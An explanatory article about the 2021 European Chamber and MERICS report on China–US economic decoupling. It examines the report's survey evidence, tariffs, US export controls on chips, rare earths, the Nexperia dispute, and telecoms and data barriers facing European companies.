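# Decoupling: Severed Ties and Patchwork Globalisation, the 2021 report by the European Chamber in China and MERICS

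## Who wrote the report, and what is it based on?

*Decoupling: Severed Ties and Patchwork Globalisation* is a report of about 100 pages on how the separation of the Chinese and American economies was affecting European companies in China. The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, a business lobby, published it on 14 January 2021 with the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin. In its press release that day, the European Chamber (2021) said the report had found that the trade war had largely failed to force companies back to their home countries, but that the technology war was doing real damage to companies and economies.

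The trade war had begun in 2018, when the Trump administration put tariffs on Chinese goods. China responded with its own, and the tariffs eventually covered nearly everything the two countries sold each other. The US government also threatened to cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, from the American chips it relied on. In 2019 it put ZTE's larger rival, Huawei, on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exporters may not send certain goods without a licence. It then tightened the restrictions, and by 15 September 2020 Huawei had lost its suppliers of the chips that power its products. The pandemic closed factories in China early in 2020, and then in Europe and America.

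In December 2020, weeks before publication, the EU and China reached a deal in principle on the Comprehensive Agreement on Investment. The deal came so late that the report is inconsistent about it. The executive summary treats it as politically concluded, but some of the recommendations still urge the EU to conclude it.

### The publishers and the authors

Fifty-one companies founded the European Chamber in 2000. By the time of the report, it had more than 1,700 fee-paying member companies, organised in 34 working groups and forums (European Chamber, 2021). It still had nearly 1,700 according to its magazine, EURObiz (2025). The European Commission and the Chinese authorities both recognise it as the official voice of European business in China. Its declared aims are greater market access and a level playing field for its members, so it has reason to oppose separation whoever causes it,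 and to press China in particular about closed markets. The report's recommendations to Beijing are largely requests the Chamber makes anyway, though its interests do not make its evidence wrong.

MERICS has a less direct stake in the subject than the Chamber. Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, set it up in 2013 and is its sole shareholder, according to MERICS's *Governance* page. The institute had about 20 full-time researchers when the report came out. The foundation gave it 33 million euros over its first ten years, according to MERICS's *Getting China right*, which also lists German ministries, other European governments and companies among its project sponsors. In 2024 the foundation still provided 52.6 per cent of a budget of just under 4 million euros, according to the accounts on MERICS's *Transparency* page. Under its published rules, MERICS does not lobby on specific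 legislation, and funders may not fix results in advance. Jörg Wuttke, the Chamber's president at the time of the report, appears on an undated list of MERICS's advisory board, but he may have joined only after the report came out.

Nine people wrote the report. Ester Cañada Amela, Tom Groot Haar, Jacob Gunter and Carl Hayward worked for the Chamber on its policy papers, publications and dealings with European institutions. The other five worked for MERICS: Mikko Huotari, its director; Max J. Zenglein, its chief economist; and Rebecca Arcesati, John Lee and Caroline Meinhardt, who specialised in Chinese technology and industrial policy.

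### What counts as decoupling

In *Decoupling*, Cañada Amela, Groot Haar and colleagues use "decoupling" broadly, to mean both the cutting of existing ties, for instance by tariffs or export bans, and the absence of ties that never formed because China kept foreign companies out of a sector from the start. A European cloud provider that has never obtained a Chinese licence is therefore a case of decoupling, even if its position has not changed since 2018.

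The authors sort the subject into four categories and nine "layers", their word for the areas in which they examine it.

| Category | Layer | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Macro | Political | Diplomatic tension, human rights pressure, Communist Party influence in companies |
| Macro | Financial | Access to capital markets and to the US dollar |
| Trade | Supply chains | Tariffs, and moving production into or out of China |
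| Trade | Critical inputs | Components, materials, machines and software that a company cannot easily buy elsewhere |
| Innovation | Research and development | Where companies innovate, with whom, and who controls the results |
| Innovation | Standards | The technical specifications that products must meet |
| Digital | Data governance | Rules on collecting data and sending it abroad |
| Digital | Network equipment | The hardware and software of telecoms networks |
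| Digital | Telecommunications services | Licences for cloud services, data centres, online shops and the like |

*Decoupling* then describes three states the world economy might reach. In "globalisation renewed", countries trust one another, follow common rules and stay closely connected. In "globalisation disrupted", conflict breaks up finance, and countries build separate digital systems and try to produce their own technology. "Patchwork globalisation" lies between the two: only some ties break, and the relationship becomes a "marriage of convenience". *Decoupling* treats renewal as unlikely even under Joe Biden, who was about to take office, because both American parties had come to see China as a strategic competitor. It gives no probabilities or dates for the scenarios, and no threshold at which a patchwork would become a disruption. The middle scenario is hard to prove wrong because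 almost any mixed outcome fits it.

### Who started it

Cañada Amela and colleagues trace the causes of decoupling to well before Donald Trump took office. They argue that China had always been selective in connecting its economy to the world's, opening sectors where it wanted foreign technology or competition and reserving others for national champions, many of them state-owned.

It did this mainly through industrial policy and control of market access. Officials at first approved foreign investments case by case, then published a catalogue of permitted sectors, and later a "negative list" of restricted or forbidden ones, which left the rest open at least on paper. The main industrial policy was the 2015 plan usually called Made in China 2025, which set market-share targets for Chinese products in ten strategic industries.

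*Decoupling* uses high-speed rail as an example of how the tools worked together. China let foreign train makers in on condition that they handed over technology, and it supported its own producers heavily. Once those producers were strong enough, state buyers gave the contracts to domestic champions, whose costs fell as their volumes grew. China did not need to change the law on foreign investment to do this.

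*Decoupling* says that "the Trump Administration may have provided the spark", but that China had already built the "powder keg". After that, each side's actions reinforced the other's. Every American restriction seemed to Chinese leaders to confirm that they had been right to pursue self-reliance, and Chamber members said in interviews that private companies and society at large were now joining what had once been a government campaign. In November 2020 the party journal *Qiushi* published an article in which Xi Jinping called for making foreign supply chains more dependent on China, to deter anyone from cutting it off.

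China's barriers and industrial plans do predate the tariffs by many years, which supports part of this account. The claim that the powder keg "was bound to ignite eventually" is much weaker, since nobody can observe what a different American president would have done. *Decoupling* also points out that the Trump administration fought over trade with Canada, Mexico, the EU, Japan and South Korea, none of which had China's system, and that Washington was reacting to a challenge to its long-held leadership. Some of the American turn towards decoupling may therefore have had little to do with market access in China. The broad definition of decoupling also tilts the account, because if sectors that never opened count as decoupled, then China was decoupling for decades before anyone else began.

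### The surveys and interviews

The European Chamber surveyed its members for evidence on companies. A general survey was answered by 120 members, and smaller surveys in the relevant working groups were answered by 13 on finance, 17 on data, 16 on critical inputs and 30 on standards. The authors also held interviews, "scores" of them according to the executive summary and "dozens" according to a later chapter, but they do not give an exact number or name the companies. The remaining evidence comes from press articles, official documents and earlier Chamber publications, which are cited in footnotes.

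In the general survey, 51 per cent of respondents said decoupling was already affecting them negatively, and 72 per cent expected it to in the future. While 36 per cent reported no impact so far, only 9 per cent expected none in the future. One in ten expected to gain, and the authors suggest they might do so by replacing American suppliers that Chinese customers no longer trusted. Only 11 per cent rated their preparation as high, while 52 per cent called it low or said they had none.

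Yet the same companies ranked decoupling last among nine business challenges, with an average rank of 5.20, where 1 was the most serious. The global slowdown came first at 3.73, followed by the pandemic at 3.99 and the Chinese slowdown at 4.02. Competition from Chinese private and state-owned companies, ambiguous rules, market access and labour costs ranked between these and decoupling. Only 0.06 points separated decoupling from labour costs.

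Respondents probably also took "decoupling" in its everyday sense, as the quarrel between Washington and Beijing. *Decoupling* uses the word more broadly, and much of what it describes is barriers related to market access (4.90) and ambiguous rules (4.79), which were separate items on the list. The answers show that respondents worried less about the quarrel than about a recession, but not that they ranked the report's whole range of problems last.

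The Chamber then asked about each layer separately. The figures below give the percentage of respondents who expected each kind of impact.

| Layer as the survey named it | Significant negative | All negative (including significant) | No impact | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital/telecoms | 34 | 85 | 12 | 0 |
| Data governance | 24 | 76 | 16 | 4 |
| Financial | 23 | 70 | 23 | 1 |
| Supply chains | 23 | 68 | 23 | 6 |
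| Standards | 15 | 68 | 22 | 5 |
| Self-sufficiency | 15 | 64 | 26 | 6 |
| Political | 12 | 59 | 34 | 0 |
| Critical inputs | 15 | 49 | 42 | 3 |

These eight layers became nine in the finished report. After the interviews, the authors split digital/telecoms into network equipment and telecommunications services, separated research and development from standards, and dropped self-sufficiency because it applied to all the others. The general survey therefore has no separate result for research and development, and only one result for two digital layers that turned out to differ a good deal. The digital question was also broad, giving as examples restrictions on digital goods, limits on telecoms licences and the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. The Great Firewall had troubled foreign companies for many years, so part of that 85 per cent is an old complaint.

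### How far the numbers can bear weight

The 120 respondents were about 7 per cent of the membership, and they chose to answer. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way for a result near 50 per cent (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 120) ≈ 0.089, at 95 per cent confidence). The gap between digital/telecoms and critical inputs is far too wide for chance to explain. Finance, supply chains, standards and self-sufficiency lie within six points of one another, so their order means very little.

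Self-selection adds a bias that can't be calculated, since companies with a grievance may have been more willing to reply. *Decoupling* gives no breakdown by size, sector or home country, although it argues that small companies suffered more from the tariffs than large ones. Companies that had already left China were unlikely to be members. In the working-group surveys, a single company could change a result by 6 points or more, except on standards, where the figure was about 3. These surveys are therefore better read as small panels of specialists than as polls.

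The order of the questions also mattered. At the start, only 11 per cent of respondents called their exposure to decoupling high. By the end, more of them expected harm from the digital layer (85 per cent) than had expected harm from decoupling as a whole (72 per cent), and the share expecting serious harm had risen from 20 to 34 per cent. *Decoupling* attributes this to companies learning how much the subject covered as they answered. Many interviewees admitted that they had never considered their suppliers' or customers' exposure, which supports that explanation. But a long series of questions about possible damage can also lead people to report damage. To distinguish between the two explanations, the Chamber would have had to give half the sample the questions in a different order.

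The printed results contain slips. The text dates the general survey to October 2020, but the tables date it to September. In either month, respondents answered before the American election and before Washington blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, in December. But China passed its new Export Control Law in October, so respondents could have had the finished law in mind only if they answered that month. The share expecting significant harm from data rules is 24 per cent in the ranking and 30 per cent in the chapter on data, though both figures are attributed to the general survey. In the chapter on telecoms services, Decoupling attributes the general survey's digital figures, 34 and 51 per cent, to the data survey, which had 17 respondents and could not have produced those percentages. These errors do not overturn any main result, but they are a reason not to rely on any single figure.

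The most important limit is that a count of worried companies does not measure damage. Critical inputs came last in the ranking, but *Decoupling* warns against taking much comfort from that. Nearly every company uses digital services, while far fewer depend on one irreplaceable chip. But a carmaker that loses its semiconductors stops making cars, which is much worse than the costly nuisance a bank faces when it can no longer send staff data abroad. As an invented example, suppose 90 companies each have annual sales of 100. If digital barriers cost 85 of them 2 per cent of their sales, and a chip embargo closes the other 5, the total loss is 170 from the barriers and 500 from the embargo.

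The survey contains a hint of this. Among companies that expected any harm from critical inputs, 31 per cent expected it to be significant, about the same proportion as for data (32 per cent) and finance (33 per cent), and well above that for standards (22 per cent). "Significant" was the highest grade on offer, so a company expecting a higher bill and one expecting a closed factory could have given the same answer.

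Cañada Amela and colleagues did not follow the survey's ranking when they graded the layers by urgency. They placed finance, which ranked third, among the moderate concerns, with politics and the trade war. They classed standards and data as rapidly growing concerns, and critical inputs, telecoms and network equipment as already serious problems. The grading is defensible, but it rests on the interviews and their own judgement, which outsiders cannot check as they can a table.

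The European Chamber's press release claimed that the report "measures the costs of decoupling", but the report gives no monetary estimate of what decoupling had cost European companies or would cost them. The closest it comes is a statement by carmakers that running separate systems for China and the rest of the world would effectively double their research and development costs in certain areas. The section on costs otherwise relies on hypothetical companies, one with 10 per cent of its sales in China and one with 50 per cent. *Decoupling* acknowledges in its closing chapter that the costs are "not well established" and asks governments to fund institutions that could measure them.

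## What did it find about semiconductors and supply chains?

The trade war did limited harm to most large European companies because they made goods in China mainly to sell them there. Many of the multinationals that the European Chamber interviewed already bought up to 80 or 90 per cent of their supplies for the Chinese market inside China, so tariffs didn't apply to most of this business.

Companies that did ship goods between China and America could often reroute them. A chemical company described one of its customers, a furniture maker whose Japanese plants had supplied Japan, South Korea and Taiwan while its Chinese plants exported mostly to the US. When the tariffs came, the furniture maker switched its Japanese plants to supplying America and its Chinese plants to supplying the Asian markets. Rerouting raised companies' costs, since they had arranged their old supply chains for efficiency,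 but by far less than a 25 per cent tariff would have. The furniture story is second-hand and comes without figures, but it illustrates a general weakness of tariffs between two countries, which is that a company with plants in a third country can avoid them.

Smaller companies were less able to do this. They relied more on suppliers and customers abroad, often made specialised goods from specialised parts, and in many cases sold to a single customer in China. Smaller furniture producers in China had to sell there or to countries other than the US, or consider building plants in other countries.

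### Who pays a tariff

*Decoupling* includes a table showing who ends up paying the tariffs when companies cannot avoid them. Who pays depends on whether the company is buying or selling the taxed part, and on how easily the buyer can find another supplier.

| | Other suppliers exist | No other supplier exists |
|---|---|---|
| Company selling the taxed part | Cuts its price or loses the sale | Keeps its price |
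| Company buying the taxed part | Switches supplier or gets a discount | Pays the tariff |

*Decoupling* gives the example of medical devices. Many companies around the world make parts for syringes, so a syringe maker in China can drop an American supplier that has become too expensive. MRI machines need highly specific parts, so a company assembling them in China will probably have to pay the tariff.

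Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American part costs 100 euros and China puts a 25 per cent tariff on it. If nobody else makes the part, the Chinese factory pays 125. If a Malaysian company sells the same part for 102, the American supplier has to cut its price to 81.60 to compete (81.60 × 1.25 = 102). The table describes the short run, since a company that keeps losing money on a tariff will look for a way to avoid it, as the authors acknowledge.

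These findings apply to tariffs of about 25 per cent. *Decoupling* warned that tariffs have no upper limit and could in theory stop trade in particular goods. In April 2025 Washington raised its tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent and Beijing raised its own to 125 per cent. They agreed on a truce the following month.

### How American export controls reach European products

An export control can stop a sale altogether, while a tariff only makes the part more expensive. Rerouting supply doesn't help if the control also covers goods made in other countries. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, can apply them to European products by combining three rules.

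The Entity List determines which buyers are restricted. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on it, according to BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that an organisation has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. It can add a name by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one. By August 2020 the list included Huawei and 152 of its affiliates outside the US, and BIS generally presumed it would refuse licences for sales to them.

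The list restricts only goods that fall under US export law. That law covers all goods made in America, but it covers goods made in Germany only in certain cases.

One of these cases comes from the de minimis rule on American content. According to BIS's *Guidelines for De Minimis Rules* (2025), exporters count only "controlled" content, meaning American components that would themselves need a licence for the destination country, so they have to classify each component. For most destinations, including China, the product stays outside US law if this content makes up 25 per cent or less of its value. The threshold is 10 per cent for a few countries such as Iran and North Korea. For some sensitive goods there is no threshold, so any controlled content brings the product under US law, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*.

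Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, what matters is how a company made the product. BIS wrote a version of the rule for Huawei in May 2020, and widened it in August after commenters pointed out ways in which Huawei could still obtain foreign-made chips. Since then the rule has applied when two conditions hold:

- The product results directly from certain American technology or software, or comes from a plant whose essential equipment does.
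- The seller knows that Huawei or a listed affiliate is a party to the deal, or that the product will go into something that one of them makes or buys.

Testing machines count as essential equipment, according to BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product (FDP) Rule as it Relates to the Entity List* (2022). A chip can therefore fall under the rule even if the only American machine in the factory is the one that tests it.

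Suppose a European company wants to sell Huawei a module worth 100 euros, of which 20 euros is controlled American content. The module is below the 25 per cent threshold, so it doesn't need a licence under that rule, but it would if Washington lowered the threshold to 10 per cent. If the company makes the module with covered American equipment, however, it already needs a licence under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, even if the module contains no American parts. A module that neither rule covers may still contain a chip that is covered. If its maker knows that the module is going to Huawei, either the chip supplier or the module maker needs a licence for the chip.

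*Decoupling* gets the relationship between the two rules wrong. It says that foreign products below the 25 per cent threshold "are exempt from the Foreign Direct Product rule". There is no such exemption, because BIS lists the two rules as separate grounds for control, and either is enough to bring a product under control. BIS had published guidance on the subject on 18 December 2020, less than a month before the report came out. The law firm Barnes Richardson noted in its summary, *Foreign Direct Product Rule Guidance* (2021), that products below the threshold could still fall under US law.

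The mistake matters because *Decoupling* uses the threshold to explain why the Huawei restrictions had not affected most European chipmakers. From August 2020, low American content no longer protected a chipmaker that used covered American machines to fill an order for Huawei. The report's table of export rules describes the Foreign Direct Product Rule correctly, including the part about equipment, so this seems to be a drafting error. Still, it makes a lower threshold look like the main danger, although Washington already had a stronger tool.

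### What China could do in return

China's own Export Control Law came into force on 1 December 2020. It covers military, nuclear and "dual-use" goods (those with both civilian and military uses), and allows the government to impose targeted embargoes to protect "national security and interests". By the end of the year the commerce ministry had also added some kinds of AI to its catalogue of restricted technologies.

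In September 2020 the ministry published rules for an Unreliable Entity List. It can list foreign companies if it considers them a danger to national security or decides that they have discriminated against Chinese firms, and can then fine them or restrict their trade and investment. *Decoupling* describes the authorities as hesitant to use the list, but companies were already taking it into account. The likely targets were mostly American, such as Qualcomm, Apple and FedEx, though Nokia, Ericsson and HSBC were also mentioned in connection with disputes over Huawei.

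Beijing could also cut off exports without using any law. In September 2010, during a dispute with Japan over a maritime incident near the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands, shipments of Chinese rare earths to Japan stopped. These metals go into magnets, motors and many kinds of electronics, and China dominated their production. The Chinese government denied an embargo and attributed any suspensions to the companies themselves or to environmental policy, but Japanese companies insisted that it was real. Over the next decade they used less of the metals, recycled more and found other suppliers, which reduced their dependence on China but was expensive. The EU had made much less progress by 2020, when it still got 98 per cent of its rare earths from China.

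### How much companies depended on critical inputs

The Chamber's survey on critical inputs was small. The published percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so 15 companies must have answered these questions. Eleven of them imported 15 per cent or less of their components for China by value. But four (27 per cent) said that their products relied on American chips or software for which there was no alternative, and three (20 per cent) said the same about their manufacturing equipment. Even if the Chamber had picked the companies at random, four out of 15 would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 8 and 55 per cent.

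*Decoupling* also claims that the "vast majority" of companies imported 15 per cent or less of both their components and their equipment. This overstates the result for equipment, since only nine of 15 companies imported that little and four imported more than half.

The share of imports by value is a poor measure of dependence. One maker of advanced industrial tools said it relied on an American processor with no substitute, and that losing it would effectively close its operations in China. Most companies in the survey thought they could find Chinese replacements for their critical components or equipment, but with some loss of quality, higher costs or compatibility problems.

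Several European carmakers made certain high-tech components only in Europe or America because they worried about quality or about losing their intellectual property. When pandemic lockdowns closed those factories in 2020, the carmakers' Chinese plants had already reopened, but they lacked crucial parts until the companies obtained exemptions from the lockdowns.

Late in 2020, carmakers in China ran short of the chips for electronic control units, the small computers that run a vehicle's systems. A modern car has dozens of these units, sometimes more than 100. The pandemic had disrupted chip production, and Chinese companies had been stockpiling chips. Carmakers used the chips they had in their most profitable models and shut down much of their other production. Suppliers expected to need six to nine months to catch up with demand, but carmakers were still short of chips in 2022.

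*Decoupling* presents the chip shortage as an accidental preview of what a deliberate cut-off could do. Carmakers interviewed for the report said it would be "catastrophic" if China lost access to American chips alone. The comparison is reasonable, though the shortage may not have been entirely accidental, since Chinese companies had good reason to stockpile chips while Washington was tightening its export controls.

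### How chip controls have grown

Most of the companies interviewed thought they were unlikely to lose their critical inputs completely. They expected controls to target individual Chinese companies rather than restrict exports broadly. They were wrong about the most advanced chips. In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for sales of advanced AI chips, and of equipment for making advanced chips, to any buyer in China. It has since expanded these controls "in fits and starts", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But the controls left out the ordinary chips that go into most cars and machines, so most European manufacturers in China avoided the total loss of supplies that carmakers had feared.

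Many Chinese companies got around the restrictions by renting computing power from data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires exporters of advanced AI chips to get a licence, wherever the chips are going, if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is based there. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to circumvent the existing restrictions on shipping chips.

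The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of computing power. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters cannot use the de minimis rule to avoid the licence, and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain one. BIS also introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because companies there might divert them. The members had imagined controls on particular Chinese companies inside China, but this one applies to nearly all Chinese companies, anywhere in the world.

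*Decoupling* anticipated US policy better than the companies interviewed for it did. It described two ways Washington might tighten its rules. Washington could lower the 25 per cent threshold, or it could apply the Foreign Direct Product Rule to more Chinese organisations while adding to the Entity List. Washington mainly did the second. In April 2026 the general threshold for China was still 25 per cent, but BIS had created versions of the Foreign Direct Product Rule for two further groups of listed organisations and had abolished the threshold for certain chipmaking machines.

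*Decoupling* also correctly expected the US to try to coordinate export controls with its allies. It mentioned ASML, a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. ASML had stopped selling its most advanced machines to China after American officials persuaded the Dutch government not to renew its export licence. *Decoupling* said that joint controls with countries such as the Netherlands and Japan would probably work better than American ones alone. Japan restricted exports of immersion lithography machines, an older but still advanced type, in July 2023. The Netherlands restricted the newer immersion models that September and extended its controls to older ones in September 2024.

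American law gives allies an incentive to adopt their own export controls. BIS applies no de minimis threshold to certain immersion lithography machines intended for making advanced chips, so any controlled American content brings them under US law. But it makes an exception if the exporting country also controls the machine. A government that adopts its own controls can therefore make more of the licensing decisions itself.

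### Rare earths and Nexperia

In April 2025, days after Donald Trump announced new tariffs, China began requiring licences for exports to all countries of seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Some European makers of car parts halted production lines because they could not get magnets. In October China announced controls on five more rare earths, and on foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. The latter was China's equivalent of the de minimis rule, with a far lower threshold. Beijing suspended the October measures in November as part of a truce with Washington.

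*Decoupling* warned that Beijing had become more likely to exploit Europe's dependence on rare earths. The report predicted that this would happen if the EU provoked China by expanding its export controls or applying more pressure over human rights. But in 2025 European companies lost supplies because of a quarrel between China and the US.

The deliberate car-chip shortage came later that year and involved Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. In September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself the power to block decisions at the company because it feared Wingtech would move technology and production out of Europe. A court in Amsterdam then suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive. In October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packaged most of its chips, and carmakers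 on several continents began to run short. Honda had to cut production in North America. In November China eased the ban and the Dutch government suspended its order.

*Decoupling* foresaw that a government could stop car production by cutting off chips, but it mostly considered the US doing this to China. Carmakers in the report worried that their factories in China would lose access to American technology. The report said China was unlikely to be able to restrict semiconductors as effectively as the US could, but warned that it could retaliate through its strong position in many industrial goods. Nexperia's chips were far from cutting-edge, but they gave Beijing leverage because carmakers needed them immediately and most of them passed through one Chinese factory.

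The dispute continued in late 2026. On 3 November, Wingtech announced that Nexperia was suing it (Nieuws.nl, *Nexperia daagt Chinese eigenaar Wingtech voor rechter*, 2026). Nexperia is seeking about two billion dollars and accuses Wingtech and three other defendants of building a competing supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). On 11 November, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in Chinese courts or face penalties of up to 300 million euros. Wingtech said that it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026).

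The court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia are looking for investors to take a majority or minority stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). They deny planning to divide the company, but Wingtech says they have proposed separating Nexperia's Chinese operations from the rest.

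## What did it find about telecoms, data and artificial intelligence?

In telecoms and digital services, European companies faced limits on what they could sell and where they could send data more often than export controls on what they could buy. Before the report's launch, Jörg Wuttke told journalists that decoupling would hurt companies most in data flows, network equipment and digital services, China Economic Review reported.

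### Pressure on network suppliers from both sides

The American pressure came from the Clean Network, a programme that Mike Pompeo, Trump's secretary of state, promoted in 2020. It aimed to remove Chinese companies and technology from telecoms carriers, app stores, apps, cloud services, undersea cables and the 5G equipment that carries traffic to and from American diplomatic posts. Pompeo expected allies to join.

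Ericsson and Nokia, which compete with Huawei, could hope to win contracts it lost. But many European companies had built Chinese hardware and software into their own products. One company told the European Chamber that US authorities had asked for the nationality and location of the people who wrote a particular program. Companies began to consider separating their Chinese and American operations so that nothing from China would end up in an American network.

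The Chinese pressure was vaguer, but companies already felt it more strongly. In April 2020 China issued rules for security reviews of network purchases by operators of critical information infrastructure (CII), the networks and systems that Chinese law treats as vital to security. Reviewers considered whether politics, diplomacy or trade disputes might interrupt supplies, so a supplier's home country could count against it even if its product had no flaw. The rules did not clearly define CII, and Chamber members said that officials at all levels bought cautiously.

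Chinese officials also urged buyers to choose "autonomous and controllable" technology. The phrase officially meant secure technology, but buyers increasingly took it to mean Chinese technology. A foreign company could try to have a product certified as autonomous and controllable, but this required approval from a dozen ministries and took nine to 12 months per product even if everything went smoothly. Some companies instead sought prominent contracts with state-owned enterprises or the government to show other customers that they were acceptable.

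When the phrase first came into use, several European companies gained sales because buyers assumed that it was aimed at American suppliers and saw European ones as the safer choice. The advantage soon faded, and companies in many sectors reported scrutiny from officials, suppliers and customers. These companies expected Chinese buyers to replace them too once domestic products were good enough. A government order known as the 3-5-2 directive already required state offices to replace all foreign computers and software by 2022, including European ones.

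In the Chamber's survey on data, 94 per cent of respondents said these policies harmed their market access, and 76 per cent said they harmed their chances in bidding. The percentages fit about 16 companies, of which 15 reported harm to market access and 12 to bidding. The question was also leading, because respondents were first told that Chinese laws were directing companies to favour autonomous and controllable technology, and then asked about the effect of "these risks". The interviews are better evidence because they describe how buyers behaved.

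Market shares are further evidence of this. In December 2020 Nicolas Chapuis, the EU's ambassador to China, said that Chinese operators "massively privilege their national suppliers". He put the European share of China's telecoms infrastructure market at under 11 per cent, and contrasted this with "their market share in other countries" of more than 30 per cent. "Their" could refer to Chinese suppliers, but Chapuis was more likely comparing European suppliers' shares inside and outside China.

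### Nokia and Ericsson since 2021

The European share has fallen much further. Nokia and Ericsson together had 12 per cent of the Chinese market in 2020 and about 4 per cent in 2024, according to figures from the research firm Dell'Oro cited in *China restricts Nokia and Ericsson as Europe hesitates on Huawei ban* (Durston, 2025). State-backed buyers must now send contracts with the two companies to China's internet regulator for a security review, which can take three months or longer. The regulator does not explain how it assesses the equipment. Chinese suppliers face no such review, so they have an advantage even when the Europeans pass.

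Nokia plans to close most of its sites in mainland China by the end of 2026, according to sources cited in Reuters' *Nokia to close almost all sites in mainland China by year end*. Nokia has said only that it is adjusting its operations because its Chinese business has declined. According to Asia Times, the closures include a research centre in Hangzhou with about 1,600 jobs, and the remaining business will mainly serve existing customers. TechNode reported that Nokia had already cut its staff in Greater China from about 13,700 in 2020 to 7,200 in 2025.

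An article on the Chinese news portal Phoenix, 凤凰网's *诺基亚回应退出传闻* (2026), blames Nokia's own products and service. It points out that in July 2026 China Mobile, a state-owned operator, named Ericsson and Nokia among the leading candidates for its next 5G contracts, and that both had won part of the previous round. China has therefore not banned them. But they could still have faced an unfair review, or lost share because Chinese products were better. Retaliation could also be a cause, since Sweden, where Ericsson is based, barred Huawei and ZTE from its 5G networks in October 2020. The figures can't separate these causes, but they do show that the Chamber was right to expect European suppliers to keep losing ground.

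The Biden administration dropped the Clean Network name but kept much of the policy. In November 2022 the US telecoms regulator stopped authorising new equipment from Huawei and ZTE. In November 2026 an American jury convicted Huawei on ten criminal charges in a case about technology theft and its business in Iran, according to *Huawei Convicted on 10 Criminal Charges in US Trial Over Iran Business* (Baburajan, 2026).

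The EU moved more slowly. It had recommended restrictions on risky 5G suppliers in January 2020 but left the decision to national governments, which disagreed. Germany waited until 2024 to agree with its operators that they would remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed requiring mobile operators across the EU to remove high-risk suppliers from their networks.

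Operators that exclude Chinese suppliers are left mostly with Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung. Those three and the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE had 96 per cent of the world market for radio network equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Shabeer (2026), in *Ericsson vs Nokia vs Huawei vs Samsung vs ZTE*. European restrictions on Huawei could therefore make up for some of what Ericsson and Nokia have lost in China.

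### Why a carmaker needed a telecoms licence

China requires a licence for what it calls value-added telecommunications services (VATS). These include cloud services, data centres, private networks and many online platforms, so companies outside the telecoms business may need a telecoms licence. For most of these services, foreign investors could own no more than half of the licensed company, so a European company that wanted to offer them had to form a joint venture with a Chinese one.

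This undid some of the market opening that China had announced elsewhere. Foreign insurers could own their Chinese businesses outright, for example, but to sell digital insurance they still needed a joint venture with a local company that had the right internet licence. Carmakers had not received the licences they needed for the cloud and navigation services in their vehicles, so they had to work with Chinese providers.

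Outside China, a carmaker could connect its vehicles to one cloud platform and send the same update to all of them. In China, it had to use a local provider's cloud and adapt its software to it, which left it maintaining two versions that might not work together. Banks, shipping companies and chemical producers had the same complaint, because they used cloud services mainly to see information from different countries in one place.

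Companies also disliked the partners available to them. A competitor might understand the business but could learn the European company's technology. Some members preferred a "silent partner" from another industry, which could obtain the licence and would leave them alone as long as it received its dividends. To connect their own offices securely, companies had to use providers working for China's three state-owned telecoms operators. Members described these services as poor and very expensive.

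The Chamber doubted China's promises to open the telecoms sector. In February 2019 the government had announced that foreign companies could provide internet access services in Beijing, but the Chamber knew of no company that had managed to find the application form. It advised companies to assume that no meaningful opening would follow.

That was sound advice for about four years. In April 2024 China said it would allow full foreign ownership of data centres and some other services in parts of Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Shenzhen. It approved the first 13 foreign-invested companies in early 2025, including a Siemens subsidiary. The change is limited because the companies have to register and keep their facilities in the pilot areas.

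### Two pools of data

The European Chamber used a simple example to explain why data rules mattered. Suppose a Chinese company and a European company both operate in China and the EU, and both want to study what customers buy. The Chinese company can usually send its European data to China under standard contracts. It can then analyse potential users from both markets together:

1.4 billion + 450 million = 1.85 billion

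The European company has much more trouble getting its data out of China. It has to analyse data on China's 1.4 billion people and the EU's 450 million separately, and may miss patterns that would only appear in the combined data.

These figures are roughly the populations of China and the EU, and no company has all of those people as customers. The example also assumes that the companies have properly anonymised their data. Neither EU privacy law nor the personal information law that China brought into force in November 2021 applies to such data. The example therefore works better for data that can still be linked to individuals, or that the Chinese authorities consider "important".

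Separating Chinese and European data hurt some companies more than others, depending on what they wanted to learn. One carmaker used Chinese data to find out which paint colours local customers liked, and gained nothing by sending it to Europe. Wind-power companies could learn more by combining data from China and Europe, because it then covered turbines working in a wider range of conditions.

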